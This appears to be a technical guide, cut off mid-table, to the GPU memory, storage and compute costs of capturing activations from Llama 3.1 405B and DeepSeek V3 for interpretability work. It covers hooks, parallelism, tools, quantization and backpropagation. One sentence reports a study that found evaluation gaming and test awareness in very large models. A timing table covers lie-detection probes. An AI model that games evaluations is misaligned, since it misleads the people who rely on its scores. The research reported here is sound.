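# What it costs to study the activations of language models above 100 billion parameters: GPU memory, disk and compute

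## The quantities that set the cost

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output to explain how it arrives at its answers. For a language model with more than 100 billion parameters, they need enough graphics processor (GPU) memory to hold the model, GPU time to run text through it, and often a lot of disk space to store the results. These requirements depend on different properties of the model, so a model that takes a lot of memory to load may need relatively little GPU time and disk space for collecting data.

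### What researchers read and change

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned during training. Computing a prediction from an input is called a forward pass. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately.

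Both parts add to the vector instead of replacing it. For the MLP, the step is

*h′* = *u* + *F*(*u*),

where *u* is one token's vector as it reaches the MLP, *F*(*u*) is what the MLP computes from it, and *h′* is what the next layer receives. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. The number of entries in it is the model's width, *d*. An activation is any vector that the model computes for one token at one place in the network. The residual stream after layer 40 for the seventh token of a prompt is one activation, and the vector inside that layer's MLP for the same token is another.

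A backward pass runs from the model's output back toward its input. The researcher picks a number at the output, such as the model's score for one word, and computes gradients, which measure how much that number would change if each earlier value changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters, while interpretability researchers mostly use them to find which activations mattered for an answer.

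Software for running models normally discards activations once later layers have used them. To study them, a researcher attaches a hook, a piece of code that copies or changes the activation at a chosen point. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of 8 billion parameters. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the hook sits inside the MLP of layer 16. It sets three entries of the last token's activation to 10, and the model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The code is about a dozen lines long and would look much the same for a model fifty times larger, but running that model would take far more memory and compute.

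Experiments differ in how much computation and storage they need. Reading activations, or changing them as in the example, requires only forward passes. Computing gradients also requires a backward pass, which takes more memory. Some researchers train a second, much smaller model on the activations, such as a probe (a classifier that detects one property) or a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks an activation into a few directions from a learned dictionary). Training one usually requires activations from a great many tokens, which adds the cost of disk space to store them.

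Smaller models take less memory, disk and compute to study, but they may lack the behavior a researcher wants to explain. Read and colleagues (2026) found evaluation gaming (exploiting a test to score well on it) in the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5 and evaluation awareness (recognizing that a test is under way) in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, but did not find these behaviors in smaller models.

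Most published work has stayed with small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. They put the practical limit at about 70 billion parameters, which a lab with good GPUs can still manage. Researchers have to split larger models across many GPUs, and often several machines, before any experiment can start.

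### Two running examples

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many expert sub-networks. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has the same architecture as V3, so the two share one column.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Dense | Mixture of experts |
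| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Layers | 126 | 61 |
| Width (*d*) | 16,384 | 7,168 |
| Released number format | BF16 (2 bytes per value) | FP8 (1 byte per value) |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) gives the dimensions of the first model, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives those of the second. Endor Labs' catalog entry for the downloadable Llama files, *meta-llama/Llama-3.1-405B*, lists 405,853,388,800 parameters in BF16. DeepSeek documents FP8 as V3's native weight format. Meta has also released code for running much of Llama in FP8.

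V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token because most of the parameters are in experts that the token skips. The first three layers have ordinary MLPs. Each of the other 58 has 256 experts, of which a small gating network selects eight for each token, plus one shared expert that every token passes through. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts parameters by component, and its matrix sizes give 44 million parameters per expert. The 257 experts in a layer hold 11.3 billion parameters, and the nine that a token uses hold 396 million. Over 58 layers, the experts hold 656 billion parameters, or about 98% of the model. Counting only nine experts per layer, plus attention and the remaining parts, gives a total of roughly 37 billion.

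### Which quantity drives which cost

**Total parameters** set the memory needed to load the model, which is the parameter count times the bytes per value. Llama takes 812 GB in BF16. V3 takes about 671 GB in FP8, or 1,342 GB if the researcher's software needs BF16; NVIDIA publishes steps for the conversion. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce this memory, because the model may use any of the experts for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded.

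*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* puts V3 at 1,250 GB in BF16, and ApX's hardware requirements page, *Llama 3.1 405B*, puts Llama at 754 GB. Both figures are in binary gigabytes (2^30 bytes), so they are about 7% smaller than the same sizes in decimal gigabytes. The difference can matter when a model only just fits.

**The number of active parameters determines the compute per token.** Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter per token. A backward pass through the whole model, as in training, takes about four more. For Meta's training run, this rule gives 6 operations × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the total that the Llama Team reports. The rule omits the computation that attention uses to compare tokens, which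 becomes significant on long texts.

Converting operations into GPU-hours requires knowing the GPU's speed. Meta got about 400 trillion operations per second from each GPU when training on 16,384 H100s. At that speed, a forward pass over a billion tokens takes about 560 H100-hours with Llama and 51 with V3. DeepSeek's reported figures give a similar result for V3. Training took 180,000 hours per trillion tokens on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The forward pass accounts for a third of that, or 60 hours per billion tokens. Both companies had tuned their software heavily, so a research group should treat these figures as minimums.

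**Storage per token is proportional to width times the number of layers.** A residual-stream vector of width *d* takes 2*d* bytes in BF16, and saving one per layer multiplies that by the number of layers. Total and active parameter counts don't enter the formula. V3 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama 405B but produces about a fifth as much residual-stream data. It also produces less than Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192 and needs 1.3 MB per token. Vectors elsewhere in the network can be larger. The one inside each of Llama 405B's MLPs has 53,248 entries, more than three times the width of its residual stream.

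| Cost | Rule | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights, as released | total parameters × bytes per value | 812 GB | 671 GB |
| Memory for weights in BF16 | total parameters × 2 | 812 GB | 1,342 GB |
| Forward pass, operations per token | active parameters × 2 | 810 billion | 74 billion |
| Storage per token, one layer | *d* × 2 bytes | 32.8 KB | 14.3 KB |
| Storage per token, all layers | *d* × layers × 2 bytes | 4.13 MB | 0.87 MB |

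A model's total parameters determine how many GPUs a researcher has to rent, and its active parameters determine how many tokens those GPUs can process in an hour. A mixture-of-experts model therefore suits large batches of text. A researcher who runs one prompt at a time and thinks in between still pays for enough GPUs to hold all 671 billion parameters, but gets little benefit from having only 37 billion active.

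### GPU memory and prices in late 2026

The relevant GPUs are NVIDIA's data-center models, from the older A100 through the H100 and H200 to the B200. The rental prices come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which takes the median of on-demand rates posted across providers. The last column lists AWS's rates for prepaid reservations, from its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

| Unit | GPU memory | Working price | Basis | AWS reservation, before the October 2026 update |
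|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, one hour | 40 or 80 GB | $1.94 | Median, November 2026 | $1.48 to $2.21 |
| H100, one hour | 80 GB | $3.92 | Median, November 2026 | $4.72 to $5.19 |
| H200, one hour | 141 GB | $4.61 | Median, November 2026 | $5.97 to $6.87 |
| B200, one hour | 192 GB | $7.99 | Median, November 2026 | $12.36 in most regions |
| Object storage, one terabyte for a month | | $23 | Planning value | |
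| Fast disk, one terabyte for a month | | $80 | Planning value | |

The storage rows are less reliable than the GPU rows because they use AWS's long-standing US list prices, $0.023 per gigabyte-month for standard object storage and $0.08 for general-purpose solid-state volumes, rather than quotations from November 2026. Both prices, and the fee for moving data out, are worth checking before planning a large archive.

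The GPU medians are a reasonable default for a group with no contract of its own, but they probably overstate what many customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the median advertised H100 rate was $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in an index of actual transactions at smaller cloud companies. Prices differ even more between providers. Sarı found H200s offered at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. Jobs that save their progress can use interruptible "spot" capacity, which costs a little over half the on-demand rate for the A100, H100 and other GPUs of similar age.

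Prices also change quickly, so a budget from 2025 is no longer reliable. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed nearly flat into the spring of 2026, when some rental terms had sold out. Other measures have since risen. Tunguz (2026) reported that the B200 went from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring. AWS charged $3.93 per H100-hour in a worked example dated March 2025 and $5.97 by October 2026, according to a later update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). A sufficient budget does not guarantee access to GPUs either. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings in early November.

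Falling prices for commercial AI services do little to lower the cost of studying activations. These services usually return only text, so researchers who need activations face GPU rental prices instead. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that token prices and GPU rental prices moved in opposite directions during 2026.

When memory is the limit, a GPU's hourly price alone is a poor guide to cost. An H200 costs 18% more than an H100 but has 76% more memory. Llama in BF16 does not fit in the 640 GB of eight H100s, and Meta ran it on sixteen. Sixteen H100s cost $62.72 an hour at the median price. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, enough for the same weights, and cost $36.88 an hour. They can also hold V3 in FP8, but not in BF16. Eight B200s, at $63.92 an hour, would be enough for V3 in BF16.

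Keeping the eight H200s for a month costs about $26,900, even when they are idle. Storing one layer of V3's residual stream for 100 million tokens takes 1.4 terabytes and costs about $33 a month in object storage. Storing every layer of Llama's residual stream for the same number of tokens takes 413 terabytes and costs about $9,500 a month.

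## Running the model and reading its activations

A forward pass with hooks needs GPU memory for the weights, the key-value cache, working memory and the captured activations:

*memory* = *P* × *b* + *T* × *c* + *W* + *N* × *d* × *H* × 2

*P* is the total number of parameters and *b* is the bytes per parameter. *T* is the number of tokens in the key-value cache and *c* is the cache's bytes per token. *W* is working memory. The last term is the size of the activations captured for *N* tokens at *H* hooked layers of width *d*, with two bytes per value in BF16.

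The weights take up most of the GPU memory, at 812 GB for Llama 405B in BF16 and 671 GB for V3 in FP8. The key-value cache stores the keys and values that attention computed for earlier tokens, so the model does not recompute them for each new one. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives its size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per head × bytes per entry. Llama 405B has 126 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 entries, which comes to 516,096 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the same figure for Llama and 70,272 bytes for V3, which stores one compressed vector per layer instead of separate keys and values. A researcher who only runs the model on existing text can usually turn the cache off in research code, because a single pass processes all the tokens together.

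Working memory includes intermediate values that the software soon discards, buffers for communication between GPUs, and the scores for the next token. Both models have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, so the scores for every position in a batch of 131,072 tokens would take 34 GB in BF16. Anyone who wants only activations can skip the scores. The rest is hard to calculate in advance. An allowance of 5 GB per GPU is a reasonable start if the software processes the batch in chunks of a few thousand tokens, and a short test run will give the real value.

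The next table applies the formula to 64 prompts of 2,048 tokens each, on eight H200s with 141 GB apiece.

| GB on each GPU | Llama 3.1 405B, BF16 | DeepSeek V3, FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, divided by eight | 101.5 | 83.9 |
| Key-value cache | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Working memory (allowance) | 5 | 5 |
| Left for captured activations | 26.0 | 42.9 |
| Needed for one layer of the residual stream | 4.3 | 1.9 |
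| Needed for all layers | 541 | 115 |

V3's cache is much smaller than Llama's in total but takes slightly more memory on each GPU. Llama's cache can be split so that each GPU holds one of its eight key-value heads, but V3's compressed vector has no heads to divide, so every GPU usually keeps a full copy.

A simple hook stores its copies of the activations on one GPU, so that GPU's spare memory limits how much it can capture. With Llama, the GPU can hold activations from six layers for this batch, or from all 126 layers for about 6,300 tokens. With V3, it can hold activations from all 61 layers for about 49,000 tokens. Larger captures have to go to CPU memory as the model runs.

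### Which machines hold the model

Llama's BF16 weights exceed the combined memory of eight 80 GB GPUs by 172 GB. The vLLM project (2024), which develops a widely used program for running language models, lists sixteen A100s or eight AMD MI300Xs as alternatives to sixteen H100s or eight H200s. AMD's newer MI325X has 256 GB of memory. The table shows how much memory remains after loading the weights.

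| GPUs | Total memory | Llama, FP8 (487 GB) | Llama, BF16 (812 GB) | V3, FP8 (671 GB) | V3, BF16 (1,342 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100 | 640 GB | 153 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | 641 GB | 316 GB | 457 GB | Does not fit |
| 16 H100 | 1,280 GB | 793 GB | 468 GB | 609 GB | Does not fit |
| 8 B200 or MI300X | 1,536 GB | 1,049 GB | 724 GB | 865 GB | 194 GB |
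| 8 MI325X | 2,048 GB | 1,561 GB | 1,236 GB | 1,377 GB | 706 GB |

Llama's FP8 version takes more than one byte per parameter because Meta left attention and the first and last layers in BF16. The 487 GB figure is an estimate from the matrix sizes. For V3, one byte per parameter agrees well with measurements. Vultr's *GPU memory profiling* lists about 83 GB of weights per MI325X for DeepSeek V3.2, a later model of the same size, and splitting 671 GB across eight GPUs gives 84 GB each.

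Keeping some of the weights in CPU memory lets these models run with less GPU memory. vLLM calls this a last resort, since the GPUs have to fetch those weights again on every forward pass. It can still be useful for a mixture-of-experts model. Zhao and colleagues mention that KTransformers runs the full V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a roughly $10,000 server with one consumer GPU. That is fast enough to try a few prompts, but generating a million tokens would take about 14 hours.

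### Hooks on a model split across GPUs

When a model is split across GPUs, each GPU runs its own copy of the program, called a rank. A hook on one rank can read only the values on that GPU.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the GPUs. In the MLP, as vLLM's guide to distributed inference describes, each GPU holds some columns of the first matrices, so it computes only part of the MLP's inner vector. With Llama on eight GPUs, each part has 6,656 of the 53,248 entries. Each GPU then multiplies its part by the matching rows of the last matrix, which gives a vector with the full width of 16,384. The MLP's output is the sum of the eight GPUs' vectors. An operation called an all-reduce computes this sum and gives it to every GPU. Attention works in a similar way, with 16 of Llama's 128 heads on each GPU.

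After the all-reduce, every GPU has the same complete residual stream, so capturing it from one rank is enough. vLLM-Lens, a plugin that adds hooks to vLLM, captures activations on rank 0 only but applies steering on all ranks, according to its documentation, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behavior. If only rank 0 added the vector, the other seven GPUs would compute their share of each later layer from the original residual stream. The model would still produce text, and the researcher might conclude that steering has a weak effect.

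In some configurations, reading activations from one rank is not enough. In data parallelism, different GPUs process different prompts, and in sequence parallelism they hold different tokens of the same prompt, so rank 0 has only some of the activations. Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs. With V3's 256 experts on eight GPUs, each GPU has 32, and a hook inside an expert captures activations only for the tokens that the gating network sent there. The residual stream is complete again once the GPUs have exchanged and added the experts' outputs.

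Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different GPUs and passes the residual stream from one group to the next. Meta ran Llama in BF16 this way across two machines, with tensor parallelism inside each machine, where the connections are fastest. If each machine has 63 layers, a hook on layer 100 has to run on the second machine, and capturing every layer requires reading from one rank on each machine. In vLLM's tests without InfiniBand, a fast network for connecting machines, this arrangement gave 6.6 times the performance of sixteen-way tensor parallelism. With InfiniBand, the two performed similarly.

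Some activations, such as the MLP's inner vector, remain split across GPUs, so a researcher has to collect every part. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced DMI-Lib, a tool that records the part on each GPU and labels it with that GPU's position in the split. The researcher joins the parts afterward, which avoids extra communication during the run.

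### Telling requests apart

Research code usually gives a hook a tensor with separate dimensions for prompts, tokens and width. It pads short prompts to the length of the longest, so the researcher has to ignore the padding.

Inference engines such as vLLM avoid padding by joining the tokens of all current requests into one long list. Suppose the engine is processing a five-token prompt for one request, generating a single token for another, and processing three tokens for a third. The hook receives nine vectors in a row, and the tensor doesn't show where each request begins. On the next step the list may contain different requests, because the engine adds new ones as soon as others finish.

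vLLM-Lens uses the engine's own records to separate them. One list gives the boundaries, here 0, 5, 6 and 9, and another gives the request for each segment. The plugin can then capture activations for one request while steering another in the same batch. It also drops surplus vectors at the end, because vLLM sometimes computes a little further than the text it returns. Someone writing their own hook for an engine would have to reproduce all of this, and handle long prompts that the engine processes in several pieces.

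### When to move activations to the CPU

If the researcher needs just a probe's score or an average over many tokens, the hook can compute it on the GPU and keep only the result. Otherwise, the researcher should move the activations to CPU memory if they won't fit in the GPU's spare memory.

The connection between GPU and CPU then limits speed. At the rate Meta reached in training, eight H100s or H200s would process about 4,000 tokens per second with Llama and 43,000 with V3. Saving every layer would produce 16 GB per second for Llama and 38 GB for V3, compared with a nominal limit of 64 GB per second for a PCIe 5.0 connection. V3 produces more data because it processes tokens so much faster, even though each token's activations take less space. Two terabytes of CPU memory would fill in about two minutes with Llama and in less than one with V3. Saving a single layer produces well under 1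 GB per second for either model.

Most research software is slower than this, partly because of how it copies data. Yu and colleagues ran 500 requests through models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on an H100, with seven hooks per layer. PyTorch hooks added 34% to 60% overhead because the model pauses until each copy finishes. DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% because it first copies activations to a reserved area of GPU memory, then a separate process moves them to the CPU while the model continues running.

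That approach works only while the connection can keep up with the data. When Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 hooks, including the large tables of attention weights, DMI-Lib's overhead rose to between 575% and 726%, not far below the 807% for PyTorch hooks. At that point, recording fewer layers or tokens helps more than better software.

### How fast vLLM-Lens runs

The vLLM-Lens developers compared their tool with others on one GPU. They used OPT-30B, an older 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, to generate 1,000 responses to prompts from the Alpaca dataset, and captured the residual stream at one layer for every token. For tools that do not choose their own batch size, they started at 512 and halved it until the run fit in memory.

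| Compared with | Speed of vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 times as fast |
| NNsight 0.6.3, running on vLLM | 10.6 times as fast |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times as fast |
| vLLM without capture | About 20% slower |

The NNsight result is out of date. In a provisional test of a newer version, NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. The developers of vLLM-Lens had also tuned it on the cluster where they ran the benchmark. The advantage of vLLM-Lens over Hugging Face Transformers, the usual library for loading open models, seems more secure because vLLM generates text much faster. That advantage would probably be smaller for processing existing text, where vLLM's scheduling of new tokens matters less.

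A ten-hour job with vLLM-Lens on eight H200s costs about $370 at the median price. At one-eighth of the speed, the same job would cost about $3,000.

The developers also ran larger models across several machines, each with four H100s, to evaluate three lie-detection probes on 371 examples from a role-playing dataset.

| Model | Parameters | Machines | H100s used | Time (min:s) | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
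| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 2 | 1:58 | 0.07 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 4 | 1:56 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 16 | 3:22 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 (FP8) | 745 billion | 5 | 20 | 5:43 | 1.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 16 | 4:26 | 1.18 |

At $3.92 per H100-hour, the evaluations of the three largest models cost between $3.50 and $7.50 each. Loading a model can cost more than evaluating it. Reading V3's 671 GB from a shared disk at 2 GB per second takes almost six minutes, while all sixteen GPUs sit idle. It therefore makes sense to run many experiments each time the model is loaded.

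These times show that probes on trillion-parameter models are practical. They don't show how vLLM-Lens compares with other tools at that size, because its developers could not get NNsight's vLLM version to run across machines without running out of memory. All the models above 100 billion parameters in the table are mixtures of experts, so the results are a poor guide to Llama 405B, which needs about eleven times as much compute per token as V3.

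### Capturing every layer in one pass

Researchers often capture activations at every layer to see how a prediction develops. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to get scores over the vocabulary. Doing this for every layer and every generated token can quickly increase compute and memory use.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, reduced both by separating capture from projection. While the model generates text, their software saves only the newest token's vector at each layer. It converts the saved vectors to vocabulary scores after generation has finished, and then keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. For 1,500 tokens and the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors take

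1,500 × 8,192 × 80 × 2 bytes = 1.97 GB

for one activation type, such as the MLP output. Saving the attention output and the residual stream as well brings the total to 5.9 GB. Full vocabulary scores would take about 31 GB per type.

The method was up to 41 times as fast as the baseline. Generating 500 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B on four RTX A6000s (48 GB workstation GPUs) took 20 seconds instead of 833. However, the baseline ran the model again for each of the model's 32 layers, so avoiding those repeated passes could account for most of the gain. A researcher who already captures all layers in a single pass would probably not see a similar improvement.

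The largest model that Desai and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, and they did not measure a speed-up for it because the baseline ran out of memory. Errors in the paper also make its other results harder to rely on. It gives both 75 and 61.3 seconds for the same 1,500-token run, a table of average speeds still has a reminder to replace dummy values, and another table lists layers 35 and 62 for a model with only 32 layers. The memory calculation does not depend on these results. The same formula gives 6.2 GB per activation type for 1,500 tokens with Llama 405B and 1.3 GB with V3, which is small enough to keep on the GPU.

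### Inference engine or research code

Inference engines are fast because they fix much of the computation in advance. They merge several operations into one and record sequences of GPU instructions, called CUDA graphs, to replay later. A Python hook may therefore run only while the engine records the graph, or it may force the engine to use a slower mode. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which presents another plugin, vLLM on its own does not support reading or changing internal states. Plugins can also be slow. Yu and colleagues found that an earlier version of vLLM Hook increased the wait for the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds, even at one request per second.

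Research code based on Hugging Face Transformers lets a hook reach almost any component, and it can compute gradients, which inference engines generally cannot. Its main drawback is speed, and running it on more than one machine takes extra work. Hugging Face's *Distributed inference* recommends its tensor parallelism for a single machine, which suits eight H200s but not sixteen H100s spread across machines. NNsight also lets researchers send experiments to NDIF, a shared service that runs the model for them.

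Some values are hard to get with either approach. FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, never writes the full table of attention weights to memory, so a hook can't capture them unless the researcher switches to a slower method. Hooks can also change the result slightly by preventing the software from merging operations. Yu and colleagues found identical outputs for most hook positions in a small Qwen model, including the residual stream, but small differences when they hooked attention's queries and keys in BF16.

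For probes and steering on the residual stream, vLLM-Lens is probably the better choice above 100 billion parameters. Hooking other positions requires changes to its source code, so research code makes more sense for exploring a new component on a few prompts. Researchers can also combine the two by generating the text with an inference engine, saving the token IDs, and running one forward pass over the finished text in research code. This avoids slow generation, but the activations may differ slightly from those during generation because the two programs round differently.

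### Effects of quantized weights

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. It changes the weights slightly, which changes the activations too.

This is a minor concern for V3 at FP8, because FP8 is the model's native format and converting the weights to BF16 does not recover any lost detail. Zhao and colleagues show that the vectors between components are in BF16 anyway, so a residual-stream hook on the FP8 model still captures two-byte values.

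Llama's FP8 version approximates a BF16 model, and most of the evidence for its quality comes from its answers. In vLLM's test, it scored 95.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with Meta's 96.8% for BF16. Neural Magic (2024) reports that its separate FP8 version keeps 98.7% of the original's average benchmark score. But benchmarks can miss serious errors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an early FP8 version that scored well but occasionally produced corrupted responses. Very large activations on some tokens, such as dates, caused the problem, and Meta fixed it by limiting the scaling factors that convert values to FP8.

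Two studies looked at activations directly, both on much smaller models. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding the model's weights. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its values in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Latents that survived | Change in perplexity |
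|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At seven bits the model's predictions improved, even though almost a fifth of the latents had changed noticeably. The 4-bit result is probably too pessimistic for models that people use. Duan used the simplest rounding method, which badly damaged the model's predictions, and better methods exist.

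Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, found that quantization had smaller effects on steering vectors in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed each vector separately in the original and quantized models and compared the directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.989 to 0.998 at eight bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at four. A steering vector is an average over many examples, so some rounding errors may cancel out, whereas Duan compared latents token by token. Quantization can still make a model perform worse when the directions stay similar. For example, Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K fell from 54.5% to 36.5% at four bits without any steering.

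Neither study tested FP8 or a model above 10 billion parameters. Eight-bit weights seem acceptable for probes and steering vectors if the researcher trains and uses them on the same version of the model. Four-bit weights need more caution, although people are already considering them for generating text with models of this size. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), for example, simulates Llama 405B at four bits. Before applying an existing probe or sparse autoencoder to a quantized model, it is worth running a few thousand tokens through the original and quantized versions and comparing their activations at the relevant layer.

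There is little reason to risk using the FP8 version of Llama. At median prices, eight H100s, which are enough to hold it, cost only $5.52 an hour less than the eight H200s that hold the original in BF16.

### Common failures

Partial or misaligned activations can be harder to notice than running out of memory, which produces an error. They often have a plausible shape, so the problem may not show up until a probe performs badly.

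| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Out of memory while loading | The weights do not fit, or the software converted FP8 to BF16 | Compare the weights' size in the loaded format with the GPU memory |
| Out of memory on the first long prompt | Working memory, often vocabulary scores for every token | Use smaller chunks and skip the scores |
| Memory use rises with every batch | The hook keeps its copies on the GPU | Move them to the CPU after each batch |
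| The operating system stops the program without a GPU error | CPU memory is full | Write to disk more often or save fewer layers |
| A vector has 6,656 entries instead of 53,248 | Tensor parallelism split it eight ways | Collect the parts from all ranks |
| The width is right, but ranks have different values | The hook ran before the all-reduce | Move the hook to a later point |
| Some layers are missing | They are on another pipeline stage | Capture from one rank per stage |
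| Fewer vectors than prompt tokens | The engine reused its cache for a repeated beginning | Turn off prefix caching |
| More vectors than expected | Padding, or special tokens from the chat format | Match vectors to the token numbers that the model received |

Prefix caching can leave gaps in the recorded activations. When several prompts begin with the same instructions, the engine can reuse the earlier keys and values and skip the forward pass for those tokens, so the hook captures no residual stream activations for them. This is easy to overlook because the generated text doesn't change.

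vLLM can also return an incomplete residual stream on a single GPU. In its Llama code, a layer passes on two tensors: the latest MLP output, and the running total before that output. The residual stream is their sum. A hook that saves only the first tensor gets a vector of the right width that leaves out everything the earlier layers contributed.

A short test can catch many of these errors before a long run. The researcher captures the residual stream after the last layer for one prompt, applies the model's final normalization and output matrix, and compares the result with the model's own output scores. The two sets of scores should match at every position, apart from small rounding differences. Repeating the test with several prompts of different lengths in one batch also checks that the software has assigned each vector to the right request.

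## Backpropagating through the model

Only some interpretability methods need gradients. These methods require software that can backpropagate through the model and enough GPU memory to store many values that a forward pass would normally discard.

| Method | What it gives the researcher | Where gradients pass through the model's layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The effect of replacing one activation | Nowhere |
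| Steering, the logit lens, probes and SAEs trained on stored activations | Various | Nowhere |
| Attribution patching | An estimate of the patching effect for every activation at once | From the output to the earliest layer studied |
| Attribution graph | A map of how learned features influence each other and the output | From each feature on the map to earlier layers |
| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer for reading activations as words | From the last layer to all earlier layers |
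| End-to-end SAE fine-tuning | An SAE that preserves the model's predictions | From the output to the SAE's layer |

Gradient-based methods differ greatly in how many backward passes they need. Attribution patching needs one per pair of prompts. An attribution graph needs one for each feature whose causes it traces, often thousands. It also first requires a dictionary, such as a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the model's MLPs. A Jacobian lens needs thousands of backward passes per prompt.

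### Frozen weights, small modules and full fine-tuning

Most of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged, which makes them far cheaper than training. Take one matrix multiplication in the model, *y* = *Wx*, and let *m* be a score at the output, such as the model's preference for one word over another. The backward pass arrives from the later layers with *g*, the gradient of *m* with respect to *y*. It can then compute two things:

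∂*m*/∂*x* = *W*ᵀ*g*  and  ∂*m*/∂*W* = *g* *x*ᵀ.

The gradient for the activation *x* is a vector, and computing it requires only *g* and the weights already in memory. The gradient for the weights is a matrix as large as *W* and is used only to update *W*, so the software can skip it when the weights are frozen. The backward pass then takes about two operations per active parameter, the same as a forward pass, instead of the four it takes in training. Frozen weights also need no optimizer state, because Adam keeps running averages only for the parameters it updates.

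PyTorch, which most research code uses, treats a model's parameters as trainable unless the researcher turns this off. If the researcher forgets to do so with Llama 405B, the first backward pass will try to allocate another 812 GB for weight gradients. Once the parameters are frozen, the researcher also has to mark an early activation, such as the output of the embedding layer, as needing a gradient. Otherwise PyTorch does not record the computation needed for the backward pass.

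Training a small added module requires gradients and optimizer state only for that module. At the usual 16 bytes per trained parameter, a steering vector for Llama takes 262 KB. An SAE with 131,072 latents has 4.3 billion parameters at Llama's width and takes about 69 GB. Fine-tuning the SAE end to end also requires passing gradients through every layer after it, but not the layers before it, so placing it halfway up the model halves the memory for saved intermediate values.

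Full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes for every parameter in the model: two for the BF16 weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for Adam's two running averages. That comes to 6.5 TB for Llama and 10.7 TB for V3. Six machines with eight H200s each, which together cost $221 an hour, would hold Llama's 6.5 TB but leave little room for activations.

CPU memory can replace some of those GPUs. *OOM* (2026) presents a system that trained all the parameters of Qwen3.5-122B, a mixture-of-experts model, on four H100s. It kept most of the training state in 1.5 to 1.6 TiB of CPU memory and processed up to 10,900 tokens per second. At the same number of bytes per parameter, Llama would need more than 5 TB of CPU memory, which few servers have.

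### What a backward pass has to keep

The gradient of a nonlinear operation depends on its input, so the software has to save that input during the forward pass. Multiplying two activations together, as attention does with queries and keys, requires saving both.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up these values for one layer during training:

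*memory per layer* = *s* × *b* × *d* × (34 + 5*as*/*d*) bytes

Here *s* is the number of tokens in each sequence, *b* is the number of sequences, *d* is the width and *a* is the number of attention heads. The next table breaks down the 34 and gives the corresponding count for a Llama 405B layer with frozen weights, all in bytes per token divided by *d*.

| Saved values | Original formula | Llama 405B, frozen weights |
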